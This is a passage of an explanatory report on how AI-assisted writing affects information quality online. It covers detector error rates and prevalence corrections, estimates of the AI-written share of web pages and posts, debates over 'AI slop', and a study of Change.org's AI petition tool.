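# AI-assisted writing on online platforms: its effect on information quality for readers, and the tools proposed to restore clarity

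## What is AI-assisted writing, and what counts as information quality?

AI-assisted writing is text that a large language model helped draft, rewrite or edit. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is software that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage word by word. This lets it answer a question, correct a paragraph or write an article on request. People now use these models for forum replies, product reviews, social media posts and whole books. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites a sharp rise in AI-generated posts on Medium, Quora and Reddit after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

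People disagree about how this affects readers. Critics complain that the new text is padded, needlessly complex, all alike and hard to judge. Defenders answer that models help people who write badly or in a second language convey what they know, and that the measurable harm is small. Some of the disagreement comes from imprecise terms. Gao and colleagues note that no agreed term covers both text that a model wrote and text that it only helped with, and they call all of it "AI-generated content". The term "AI-generated text" is more useful when kept for text whose wording comes wholly or almost wholly from a model.

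### From proofreading to unattended generation

Suppose someone on a home-repair forum asks why their boiler keeps losing pressure, and a member with shaky English types a reply: "had same boiler, loose pressure every week. was not leak, was expansion vessel gone flat. plumber pump it up for £90, is fine two years now."

If the member asks a model only to proofread the reply, it changes "loose" to "lose" and adds the missing words. If the member asks it to make the reply sound better, the model rewrites it: "I experienced a similar issue with my boiler, which was consistently losing pressure on a weekly basis. Following a thorough investigation, the cause proved to be a depressurised expansion vessel." This version keeps the main facts but adds a "thorough investigation" that may never have happened.

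Drafting from notes leaves more to the model. The member types "boiler pressure, expansion vessel, not leak" and gets back 300 words on the five usual causes of pressure loss, with advice to call a qualified engineer. The £90 and the two good years are missing because the member left them out of the notes, and the model, not an owner of this boiler, supplied four of the five causes. Unattended generation involves no member. A program checks the forum for new questions, sends each one to a model and posts the answer under an invented name. The answer may well be right, since a flat expansion vessel is a common fault, but it doesn't come from someone who had the boiler, and nobody read it before it was posted.

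AI-assisted writing varies in who chose the words and in who supplied and checked the content, and the two can vary independently. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, recommends that non-native speakers have a model fix their grammar, and approves of an essay that a writer and a model pass back and forth until it is good. It discourages giving a model some bullet points and posting the result unedited. One commenter on the policy objected to any line based on wording, since a person can accept a model's faulty research uncritically and then write it up in their own words. Readers may not draw these distinctions. In experiments on fiction described in PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, participants judged a story just as harshly when told that a person had used AI as a tool as when told that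 AI had written it alone.

### Five things a reader can lose

Information quality is how accurate, clear, dense, varied and easy to judge a body of text is for its readers. Text can lose one of these qualities without losing the others.

Accuracy is whether a text's claims are true, and clarity is how easily a reader understands it. Critics who call AI-assisted posts needlessly complex are complaining about clarity, which is hard to measure. *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024) reports that comments written by a model, or by people using one, scored higher on the SMOG index than comments people wrote unaided, and interprets this as a sign of better wording. But SMOG estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs, so a higher score also means a harder text. Participants in the same study were 8.51 times more likely to pick the model's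 comment as the constructive one than the human comment, so readers can evidently prefer a text that a readability formula rates as harder.

Density is how much a reader learns per minute, and complaints that AI-assisted writing is noise are mostly about low density. The EA Forum's moderators describe posts that look worth reading but contain only "a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas" and a lot of padding. Book buyers make the same complaint. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) counted phrases in 38 marketplace reviews whose writers suspected AI authorship, and found seven mentions of fluff, filler or slop, seven of wasted money or time, and one of poor writing. The sample is tiny, but these buyers complained about empty content far more often than about bad prose.

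Variety is a property of a group of texts. If forty boiler owners use the same model to write up their experience, their replies may share phrasing, list the same causes, and omit the one unusual case that would have solved a reader's problem. Researchers call this homogenisation, meaning that texts by different writers become more similar in wording, sentence structure or ideas.

Finally, readers lose the ability to judge a source. They infer qualities they cannot see, such as care or knowledge, from visible signals such as polish. The misspelt reply about the boiler was a useful signal because it suggested that the writer owned a boiler and had nothing to sell. *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop* (So and Long, 2026) argues that AI-generated content is now so plentiful and so competent on the surface that the old signals no longer work reliably. Readers still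 use them, though. In an experiment with personal messages reported by the University of Michigan, people who were told nothing about authorship thought as well of the sender as people who were told that a human had written the message.

This division fits what experts say. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people from writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology what makes AI text bad. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors, seven repetition, five low information density and five wordiness. Only one mentioned needlessly complex words, though critics often complain about them. The resulting scheme grades documents one at a time, so it catches stock sentence patterns within a text but reveals little about how similar different writers sound or whether a reader can tell who is speaking.

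### One text and the whole supply

A model can improve every post it is used on and still make a forum worse to read. Suppose the repair forum gets 100 replies a week, 50 of them useful. Members start using a model, and the number of useful replies among those 100 rises to 60. But because writing is now easier, people who would not have replied before post another 300 replies, of which 20 are useful. The forum now has 80 useful replies instead of 50, but they are spread among 400. Someone who opens replies at random must therefore read five, on average, to find a useful one, up from two.

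Readers are better off than before if votes and ranking put the 80 at the top, but worse off if the weak replies look as polished as the good ones and voters cannot keep up. A study that gives one writer a model and grades the result will miss both this effect and homogenisation. An experiment by Møller and colleagues, which Gao and colleagues cite, studied a group and found that AI tools raised participation in online discussion but made the conversation seem less authentic and lower in quality. MINT Research's *AI Slop*, a literature review, argues that the strongest case against mass-produced AI text concerns the total rather than any single item, but concedes that on this question "the empirical programme has barely begun".

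### Why comparing posts can mislead

The obvious way to learn what AI does to writing is to compare posts that used it with posts that did not. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) estimates the likelihood that a machine wrote each of 38 million comments and 4 million submissions from 51 popular Reddit communities between January 2022 and December 2024. It then compares the content of machine and human text and the engagement each received, meaning countable reactions such as likes, comments and shares.

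Comparing AI-assisted posts with other posts on a site can show how they differ, but not whether the model caused the difference, because people choose whether to use one. Someone may use a model because they have little to say, while a busy specialist may use one to save an hour, and a marketer to post fifty times a day. If the AI-assisted posts are shallow, the model may have made them so, or people who write shallow posts may be more likely to use models. Researchers call this self-selection. Adjusting for account age or past activity helps only with recorded differences between users.

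An experimenter can get round the problem by deciding at random who gets the model, usually at the price of an artificial task. A natural experiment uses an outside event instead. For about four weeks in April 2023, for example, people in Italy could not use ChatGPT, because OpenAI had withdrawn it after an order from the country's data protection authority. A researcher could compare the change in Italian posts with the change in Spanish posts over the same weeks:

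effect of losing access = (Italy during − Italy before) − (Spain during − Spain before)

If the average Italian post shrank by 12 words and the average Spanish post by 2, the estimated effect of losing ChatGPT is 10 fewer words per post. Differences in how much Italians like using AI don't bias the estimate, because the average includes all of them. The method assumes that post length would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. It also measures the effect of access rather than use, so people who never used ChatGPT, or who got around the block, dilute the result.

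### Detectors and their two error rates

Researchers seldom know which posts were written with a language model's help, and asking the writers is unreliable. When the EA Forum required members to declare AI use, some added unnecessary declarations, and others posted low-effort AI text while claiming to have substantially edited it. Large studies therefore rely on detectors, software that estimates from the text alone whether a language model wrote it, or how much of it.

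A detector of AI-written text, like a medical test, can be described by two rates. Its sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags (one minus this is the specificity). Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. If a model wrote 100 of 1,000 posts, the detector flags 90 of those and 18 of the 900 human posts, so one flag in six is wrong. If a model wrote only 10 of the 1,000, the detector flags 9 of those and about 20 human posts, so more than two thirds of its flags are wrong.

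The errors do less damage when the aim is to estimate prevalence, the share of a set of texts that is AI-written, because anyone who knows both rates can correct for them. If *f* is the share of texts flagged, *s* the sensitivity and *r* the false positive rate, then

prevalence = (*f* − *r*) / (*s* − *r*)

In the case with 100 AI-written posts, this gives (10.8% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), which is the correct prevalence of 10%. With only 10 such posts, the estimate depends on knowing *r* very precisely. A researcher who believed it to be 3% would get a prevalence below zero. Researchers can check *r* by running the detector on text from before ChatGPT, where nearly every flag must be false.

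Both rates also depend on what counts as "AI-written", and a post proofread by AI is hard to classify. The EA Forum now runs a commercial detector, Pangram, and sorts posts into four bands, from no label to almost entirely AI-written. Its moderators set the boundaries so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. This lowers sensitivity, but fewer human writers should be wrongly labelled.

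### AI slop

AI slop is a pejorative for AI-generated material that took little effort to make and offers readers little value, so the term refers to quality as well as origin. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) trace the word "slop" to about 1400, when it meant waste, and find it used on anonymous forums in the 2010s as an insult for lazily made films and similar material.

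Dictionaries define slop by the quality of the content, while others define it by how people make or share it. Merriam-Webster's definition, quoted by Solove (2026) in *What's AI Slop?*, begins "digital content of low quality" and adds that AI usually produces it in quantity. The programmer Simon Willison, who helped to spread the term in 2024, applied it to content "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it", according to MINT Research. Dwyer (2026), in *Slop is text you haven’t read, not text you haven’t written*, objects to people sharing text they haven't read. A social media user whom Willison later quoted called slop anything that "takes more human effort to consume than it took to produce". When Furze (2026), in *What is AI slop?*, ran informal polls on the question, one commenter objected that work that took a long time can be rubbish and a quick note can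 be valuable. Under any of the definitions based on conduct, the same paragraph can be slop when a colleague pastes it unread into an email and acceptable when the reader asked a model for it.

A more sceptical view is that calling something slop is mainly a social judgement. Li and Banks studied 516 Reddit posts and comments, mostly about images and video, and concluded that slop is "audience-contested", meaning that people argue over what belongs in the category. Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Why Slop Matters*, where they define slop by both formal features and human judgements. They list three typical features: superficial competence, far less effort than the result would otherwise need, and suitability for mass production.

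In the best test on text, Shaib and colleagues had three professional copy-editors mark up news articles and answers to search queries. The editors largely marked the same passages as faulty, with 64% to 80% overlap between pairs, and they agreed fairly well on which texts had factual errors or too little substance. But when asked whether a text was slop, they agreed about as often as chance would predict (Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They gave that verdict before they read the texts closely, which may have made it rougher than necessary.

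Online accusations of AI use seem to depend even more on social factors. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026) draws on 25 million comments from Hacker News and Reddit between 2023 and 2026. The share of these accusations that used a pejorative label rose more than tenfold, while older insults for fakery, such as "shill", showed no such rise. The features of prose that separate AI text from human text did not predict which human writers were accused. This finding covers only false accusations, so it does not show how often accusers are right about text that a model did write. Still, the number of times people call text "slop" is poor evidence of how much bad AI text there is. Error, padding and sameness are better measures, since trained readers can agree on at least some of them.

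### A polluted commons or a wider door

Many critics start from the idea of a commons, a resource that everyone shares and anyone can spoil. The poster gets the whole benefit of a post, while its readers put in most of the effort. If a reply takes one minute to generate and 500 people spend two minutes each on it, it uses more than sixteen hours of their time. The essayist Gwern, in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, argues from this that a comment should never take much less effort to write than to read, and that AI text which no human has improved "pollutes the commons". Gwern objects that a pasted answer adds nothing, because any reader could have put the same question to a chatbot, but does not want a ban on AI.

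Defenders of AI-assisted writing argue that it helps people take part who were once kept out because they couldn't write fluent English. The boiler owner, for example, might otherwise have stayed silent. The EA Forum rejected a ban partly because some writers find models very helpful for getting their ideas across, and Gao and colleagues cite research in which generative AI lowered the barriers for new creators. An essay in Scientific American adds that earlier waves of cheap media also let more people in, though it grants that producing content now takes almost nothing while the burden on everyone else is high. Kommers and colleagues go furthest, arguing that people want more specialised content than humans can supply and that AI fills the gap. Nishal, Sax and Kieslich (2026), in *Why AI Slop Matters, but Not Like That*, reply that this argument neglects the social and technical setting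 in which slop circulates.

The two sides mostly have different posts in mind. Gwern's complaint hardly applies to a proofread account of a real boiler, and the argument from access does little to justify a program that answers questions under an invented name. They disagree mainly about posts between these extremes, where a person with something to say uses a model to say it at three times the length. For these posts, it matters how much of what the person knew reaches the page and whether a reader can still find it.

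## How much online text is written with AI?

Three large studies from 2026 put the share of online text written with AI at about 10%, 24% and 50%. All three took their pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of public web pages into an archive roughly once a month. The figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different pages. The 10% figure covers English pages of every age, including many from long before ChatGPT. The 24% figure covers pages in all languages, but only those with a reasonable amount of text, and the 50% figure covers only newly published articles. None of the three measures what people read, because each study counts every page equally, no matter how many people open it.

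### Old pages and new pages

For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on 10,000 English pages from each of 49 web crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. The detector found significant signs of AI on 10% of pages in the latest crawl. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%.

The second figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code. These make up 10% to 15% of pages, and Pew Research Center warns that they are not a random subset of the web. News stories and blog posts, for example, are more likely to have a date than a plumber's price list. Still, Dolezal and colleagues, whom Pew cites, also arrived at 35% for websites new to the Internet Archive.

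The highest estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by the digital marketing agency Graphite. Graphite ran three commercial detectors on each of 55,400 English articles and listicles dated between January 2020 and March 2026, and counted an article as AI-generated if most of its text was AI-written or AI-assisted. By that definition, 36% of new articles were AI-generated a year after ChatGPT's release, 48% after two years and about 50% from early 2025 on.

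Graphite's figure is well above Pew's 35%, although Pew counts any page with significant signs of AI, even if those signs don't cover most of the text. Timing explains some of the gap, because Pew's figure averages everything published since November 2022, including the early months when few people used the tools, while Graphite's describes the most recent quarters. The type of page probably matters too. Companies publish articles in bulk to attract visitors from search engines, and Graphite notes that using a model saves them the hundreds of dollars a human writer would charge.

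### Correcting for detector error

A flagged share becomes a prevalence only after correction for the detector's two error rates. The formula for this, the Rogan-Gladen correction, can also be written with specificity in place of the false positive rate:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 30% of pages, the true prevalence is 0.25 / 0.85, or 29.4%. The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. In 1,000 pages, the detector misses about 29 AI pages and wrongly flags about 35 human ones. The correction can be much larger for a weaker detector. With a sensitivity of 0.725 and a specificity of 0.955, the same 30% implies a true prevalence of 37.5%.

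Those last two rates come from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which measured them for a free version of the Pangram detector. The study is the most thorough attempt so far to correct a count of the whole web. The researchers scored 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026. They included pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, and counted a page as AI if a model had generated or edited that text. They sampled separately from six tiers of sites, sorted by how well other sites link to them, and took every site in the top tier because a simple random draw would have included very few of those.

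They had set the detector's threshold to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard test collection. To find its false positive rate on web pages, they ran it on the 30 crawls from before 2022. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. Pangram's commercial model flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from the same crawls, which suggests that the free version had flagged human writing, not early machine text.

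Sensitivity was harder to measure because nobody has a list of which web pages are AI-written. The team used collections of text of known origin and excluded those the detector had been trained on, which lowered its measured sensitivity to fully AI-generated English from 0.899 to 0.725. In other languages it caught only 36% of AI text. The team then used a statistical model to estimate prevalence for each combination of language, length, link tier and domain ending, correcting for the detectors' errors. Weighted by the number of such pages in the archive, the estimate for August 2026 was 23.6% (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%).

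That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. The estimate stayed between 22.3% and 24.2% in every plausible variant of the model that let the detectors' accuracy change once after 2021. It rose to 27.7% when the researchers assumed no change, but that model fitted the data much worse. The estimate also depends largely on one detector, Pangram. The team also ran Binoculars on pages containing English, but it was nearly uninformative there. In the latest crawls, it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Pangram flagged.

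Pew sampled only English pages, so its 10% is best compared with the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues report for English pages, rather than their overall 24%. Detector error explains little of the difference. The free Pangram model, which Pew also used, flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Correcting Pew's 10% for that error rate and a sensitivity of 0.725 raises it only to about 12.6%. This correction is rough because the two teams set different thresholds.

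Most of the gap comes from the choice of pages. More than two fifths of the pages in Common Crawl are login screens, menus and other pages with too little text to judge. Visokay and colleagues excluded these pages, and estimate that the same detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages if they were included. They say that range brackets Pew's 10%, but the entire range is above 10%, so part of the difference remains unexplained.

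### Where the AI text is

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6% of pages contain it in the most-linked tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive, Harvard and the European Union. The share rises with each lower tier, reaching 27.5% in the lowest. The bottom two tiers hold 99% of sites, including those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. These tiers have about 70% of the pages but account for 79% of the growth in AI text since December 2021. The pattern barely changes when the researchers give every tier the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain endings.

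Prevalence also varies widely by domain ending. It is 29.5% on .com pages and 14.6% on .org pages, but only about 6% on .edu and .gov pages. Bestvater and colleagues found the same order but much lower figures, with about 9% on .com, 5% on .org, and 1% on .edu and .gov. English pages have nearly twice the prevalence of pages with no English, but this comparison is less reliable because the detector performs very poorly in other languages.

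Counting whole sites instead of pages gives a similar result. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 15 pages from each of 117,069 sites to find those whose prose is mostly machine-written. Combining scores across pages kept the false positive rate to about 0.12%. Mostly machine-written sites made up 2.0% of the sites that first appeared in late 2022 and 20.9% of those that first appeared in early 2026. The second figure is a lower bound because the study relied on Binoculars, which missed all 67 sites that the team generated with the website builder Wix in September 2026, although it had caught nearly all of those made with an earlier version. This may also be why Binoculars added so little to the larger study.

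### Has the growth stopped?

In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The true share is far lower according to the studies above, but their results seem to conflict on whether it is still rising. Graphite puts AI's share of new articles at 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later. Visokay and colleagues find that AI's share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

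A level share of new pages is compatible with a rising share of all pages. If AI writes half of what people publish but only 15% of what is already online, each new batch pulls the total up. As a simple model:

yearly rise = turnover × (share among new pages − share among all pages)

Turnover here is the fraction of pages in the archive that are new each year. If turnover is 30% and AI writes half of all new pages, AI's overall share rises from zero by 15 percentage points in the first year, 10.5 in the second and about 7 in the third. A plateau in AI's share of new pages can therefore explain why its overall share keeps growing, but not why it is growing faster.

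The most likely remaining explanation is that the studies counted different kinds of pages. Graphite counted only articles and listicles, whereas Visokay and colleagues counted anything with enough text, including product descriptions and small firms' websites. Many of the machine-written sites that He, Ardi and colleagues found belonged to service businesses such as plumbers and clinics. AI use may have levelled off in articles while still spreading through these other pages. Partial use could add to the difference, because a page with less than half its text written or edited by a model can count in the broader study but generally not in Graphite's.

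Established sites are also switching to AI-written text. He, Ardi and colleagues examined 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, and in 14% of them the later pages looked clearly more machine-written. When they shuffled the dates, only about 1% of sites showed the same pattern. One site on employee benefits kept its topic and its author's name, but its later posts were shorter and more formulaic.

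The acceleration might also be partly measurement error. If the detector began to flag more human pages after 2024, perhaps because people had started to write more like language models, this would look like faster growth. In a small trial, Visokay and colleagues let the false positive rate drift over time. Estimated prevalence then fell towards the end of the period and finished between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They could not tell from the data whether the rate had drifted or changed only once, so they had to assume a single change.

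Pew's uncorrected figures also accelerate. On .com pages, the flagged share rose by 1.7 points between early 2024 and early 2025, and by 3.9 points over the following year. These figures come from the same free detector, so they are only partly independent support, but Pew also ran Pangram's commercial model on seven of the crawls and found a consistent rise. The plateau and the acceleration therefore don't conflict. There is good evidence that AI's share of the web is still rising, but the rate of 8.1 points a year is much less certain.

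### What people actually read

To estimate how much of this text readers see, one can weight each page by how easily people reach it. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into tiers by PageRank, a score that can be read as the share of time someone would spend on a site if they clicked links at random. The top tier has about 4% of the pages over the whole period but 30% of the PageRank. Weighting the tiers by PageRank instead of page count lowers the overall prevalence from 24% to between 16% and 21%, depending on the middle tiers. These figures may still differ from what people read, because readers arrive through search engines, apps and social feeds rather than random clicks, and Common Crawl doesn't include pages behind a login.

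Search results are closer to what people see. He, Ardi and colleagues typed the titles of 10,000 wikiHow articles into Bing in 2025 and collected the top 20 results for each. Of the sites they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and 44% of the searches had at least one such site in the top ten. Graphite reports that AI articles mostly do not appear in Google or ChatGPT, and suspects that they get less traffic than human-written ones. Both results may be right, since they concern different search engines.

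AI text is less common in newspapers, at least in the larger ones. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 9.1% of the articles as wholly or partly AI-generated. The share was 1.7% at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Among topics, weather had the highest rate, at 28%, and war and conflict had one of the lowest, at 4%. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, co-wrote the paper, so the company has an interest in the result.

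Opinion pages are a partial exception to the low rate at large papers. In the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Russell and colleagues found AI text in 4.5% of opinion articles and 0.7% of news articles from the same period. For an article on the news site Semafor, *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, Albergotti (2026) ran Pangram a year later on a month of guest columns in the same three papers. Of 310 columns, it labelled 10 as AI and another 40 as partly AI, or 16% in all. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 4.5%, because guest columns are only part of the opinion pages.

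Pangram rated one of those columns, an essay by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College, as 100% AI-written. Schnell said that the thinking and writing were his own, and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar. If so, ChatGPT may have rewritten more than he realised, or the detector may have made a mistake. The same doubt applies to every figure here that counts edited text, since a flag shows at most that the wording resembles a model's.

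The highest figures come from social media, and from Pangram itself. The company offers a browser extension that checks posts as people scroll past them, and it asked users for permission to collect the results. According to PPC Land, the data cover 1,002,627 different posts of at least 50 words on five platforms. The Decoder gives the share that Pangram labelled as fully AI-generated between April and June 2026:

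| Platform | Posts of 50–250 words | Posts over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

These are the only large-scale data on posts known to have appeared on people's screens, but those people had all installed an AI detector. Spero argued in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the true figures are probably higher, because such people tend to mute accounts that post AI text. The figures could also be too high, if people install a detector because their feeds are already full of AI text. The Hustle's *That obnoxious LinkedInfluencer might be a bot* reports an older, higher estimate for LinkedIn from Originality AI, a rival detection company, which judged more than 54% of longer English posts to be AI-generated in a sample of about 8,800 posts that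 ended in October 2024. AI use on LinkedIn is unlikely to have fallen since then, so the difference probably reflects the detectors and the choice of posts. Neither company has published a correction for its detector's errors.

On every platform but Substack, longer posts are more likely to be AI-generated. The same is true of the wider web, where Visokay and colleagues estimate a prevalence of 30% on pages of 300 words or more and about half that on shorter ones. 404 Media suggests this is because few people would bother to generate a one-line reply and because models are wordy. But detectors also miss more AI text in shorter passages, and the web study assumed they catch the same share at every length, so the real gap may be smaller than it looks.

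## Does AI assistance make posts longer and harder to read?

AI assistance made petitions on the site Change.org longer and, by a standard formula, harder to read. After the site gave its users an AI drafting tool in 2023, the median petition grew by about half and its reading level rose by one and a half school grades. Yet people who rated a sample of petitions thought the newer ones were better written. In an experiment with student essays of a set length, AI access improved the writing without making it noticeably longer or harder to read. The effect seems to depend largely on how free the model is to lengthen the text and whether it has any information about the subject.

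### Eleven weeks without the tool

Change.org's tool uses an OpenAI model to turn a user's short description of a cause into a draft petition. The company began testing it with some users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada in April 2023 and launched it fully there at the start of October. Australians got it only in late December, which Change.org employees attributed to internal logistics. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) estimated the tool's effects using the eleven weeks from 2 October to 15 December, when the other three countries had it and Australia did not.

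Their method was difference-in-differences, as in the example of Italy's ChatGPT ban, with Australia in the role of Spain. For each country and week, they took the median length of new petitions, and they compared the 65 weeks before testing with the eleven weeks after the launch. They left out the 26 weeks of testing because they could not tell which users had the tool. Written as a regression, the calculation is:

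median length = country effect + week effect + β × access + error

The country effect absorbs lasting differences, such as Canadians always writing longer petitions. The week effect absorbs anything that changes petitions in all four countries at once. Access is 1 in the countries and weeks that had the tool and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of having the tool.

The median petition across the four countries grew by 91 words, from 110 to 201. The difference-in-differences estimate of the tool's effect is smaller, at 53.6 words (95% interval 47.1 to 60.2). Much of the remaining growth probably came from ChatGPT itself, which Australians could also use. In the last week of the comparison, the team's classifier labelled 28% of Australian petitions as AI-generated, against 68% in the countries with the tool. Both figures are somewhat too high, since the classifier also flagged 9% of petitions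 from early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

The four countries' trends did not differ detectably before the tests began, which supports the comparison. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a false launch date of October 2022, they found no effect, as expected. The results were also similar when they replaced Australia with a weighted mix of Australia and two other countries that got the tool late, New Zealand and India.

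### How the petitions changed

| Measure | Before the tool | Effect of access | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +53.6 words | +49% |
| Median reading grade | 8 | +1.49 | +19% |
| Median variety of vocabulary (0 to 1) | 0.80 | +0.049 | +6% |
| Mean similarity between petitions (−1 to 1) | 0.240 | +0.056 | +23% |

Variety of vocabulary here means the share of different words in each stretch of 50 words, so access added two or three different words per stretch. To measure similarity, Corpus and colleagues turned each petition into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists for every pair of petitions from the same week and country. Vocabulary can become more varied within each petition even as petitions become more alike, because a single model can supply the same rich vocabulary to everyone.

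Before the tool arrived, common verbs in titles included "stop" and "let". Afterwards, "implement" and "establish" became much more frequent. The share of titles containing "implement" rose from less than 1% to between 4% and 5%, and in Australia the jump came in December, when the tool arrived. Titles also became slightly less concrete, with fewer words for things a person could see or touch.

A change in who was writing petitions does not explain the difference. The number of people who wrote petitions stayed within the range that earlier trends predicted. Among people who wrote one petition before they had access to the tool and another after, the second was 39% longer. For people who had the tool both times or neither time, the second was only 6% or 7% longer.

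The added length seems avoidable. Petitions about government and politics, which were already longer than average, did not grow significantly. Word counts also dipped in mid-2024, when Change.org briefly switched to a different model. This suggests that the tool moved petitions towards a typical length, which depended on the model and the company's instructions to it. A site could presumably have made petitions shorter by instructing the model to write less.

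Some evidence from other settings suggests that AI assistance makes writing longer. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) describes an experiment with email replies on phones. People who wrote without AI averaged about 300 characters, and every AI feature tested led to longer replies with fewer errors. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) reports that LinkedIn authors who increased their use of AI also wrote longer posts.

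### What a reading grade measures

The reading grade in the Change.org study is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which, like the SMOG index, expresses difficulty in years of schooling:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word gets 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59, or grade 9.9. A rise of 1.49 grades could come from sentences about four words longer or from one extra syllable in every eight words. On Change.org, both sentences and words became longer.

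When a readability score combines word length and sentence length, short words can offset long sentences. *When Students Write with AI* (2026) compares six texts on power electronics, including three expert papers. One of these, written before generative AI, had the longest sentences of the three, averaging 20.3 words, but its fairly short words partly offset them. The study's criticism of AI-assisted writing is that it can pack several ideas into one long, grammatical sentence that takes more effort to read. The six texts can illustrate this problem, but they are too few to show how common it is.

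The formula uses only counts, so it doesn't measure grammar, logic or whether the reader knows the words. Shuffling the words within each sentence leaves the grade unchanged. The first two sentences of the misspelt boiler reply score about grade 4, while the polished version, with its "thorough investigation" and "depressurised expansion vessel", scores nearly 13. The polished version uses harder words than it needs, but a gap of nine school years greatly exaggerates the difference, and some readers would find its correct grammar easier to follow.

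The grade also doesn't reflect length. At 250 words a minute, a typical reading speed for students, the 54 extra words on Change.org take 13 seconds to read. That is trivial for someone reading one petition about their own street, but less so for someone looking through fifty.

### Better writing, no more signatures

Corpus and colleagues had 14 graduate students rate 417 of the petitions. The students scored writing quality from 1 to 5, based on whether the text was easy to follow, logically organised, clear, and free of errors. The average score was 2.73 for petitions from before the tool's launch and 3.43 for those from after it. Persuasiveness rose from 2.46 to 3.12. Petitions with a higher reading grade also tended to score higher for writing quality. Similarly, people in the study of constructive comments preferred the comments that a formula scored as harder to read.

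These ratings are weaker evidence than the length results because they compare earlier petitions with later ones, without an Australian comparison. Some of the improvement may come from ChatGPT or other changes over time. Graduate students may also handle long words better than the average petition reader. Still, such a large gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that the tool made petitions confusing.

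Better writing did not bring petitions more support. The share of petitions with at least one comment in their first 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (95% interval −6.4 to +1.3). The share that reached ten signatures fell by 5.3 points, a drop that was statistically significant in the main analysis but not when the researchers calculated the margin of error by country instead of by month. A substantial benefit is therefore unlikely, but the evidence of harm is weak.

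The results for repeat writers are inconclusive. Among those who gained the AI tool between their first and second petitions, the share whose petition received a comment fell from 40.5% to 35.7%. Corpus and colleagues take this as a sign that AI access is associated with worse outcomes. But writers who never had the tool also tended to do worse the second time, and the two declines do not differ significantly in the study's regression.

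There are several possible reasons why better petitions didn't do better. The drafts may have lacked the local facts that move people to sign, which would fit the vaguer titles. Readers may have suspected AI and trusted the petitions less, although Change.org did not tell them about the tool during those eleven weeks. Or petition writers may have felt less attached to a petition that took a minute to produce, and shared it with fewer people.

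Weak promotion is perhaps the most likely of these, because most signatures seem to come from people who follow a link from a friend, a social network or a news story. It would also explain why each extra point for persuasiveness multiplied a petition's odds of getting a comment by 2.4 before the tool, but by only about 1.2 afterwards. A well-argued petition used to come from someone who had worked on it, and who probably worked at spreading it too. With the tool, people could produce a good argument without that work. The study has no data on who shared what, so this remains a guess.

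The study also covers only one tool from 2023, with one set of instructions, so its findings may not generalise to newer models, which may write differently. Like the Italian example, it measures the effect of having access to the tool rather than using it, so the effect on petitions that did use it was probably larger than 54 words. Dividing by the share of users wouldn't show how much larger, because that method works for averages, not medians. The team's classifier can't be used to measure the difference either, because it treats a length of over 100 words as one sign of AI.

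### Why expanding notes adds so little

A longer post may contain new information or only padding. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (2024), a study of how models answer questions, defines an answer as verbose if it could be shortened without changing its meaning. Whether an AI-expanded post is verbose in this sense depends on where the added material came from.

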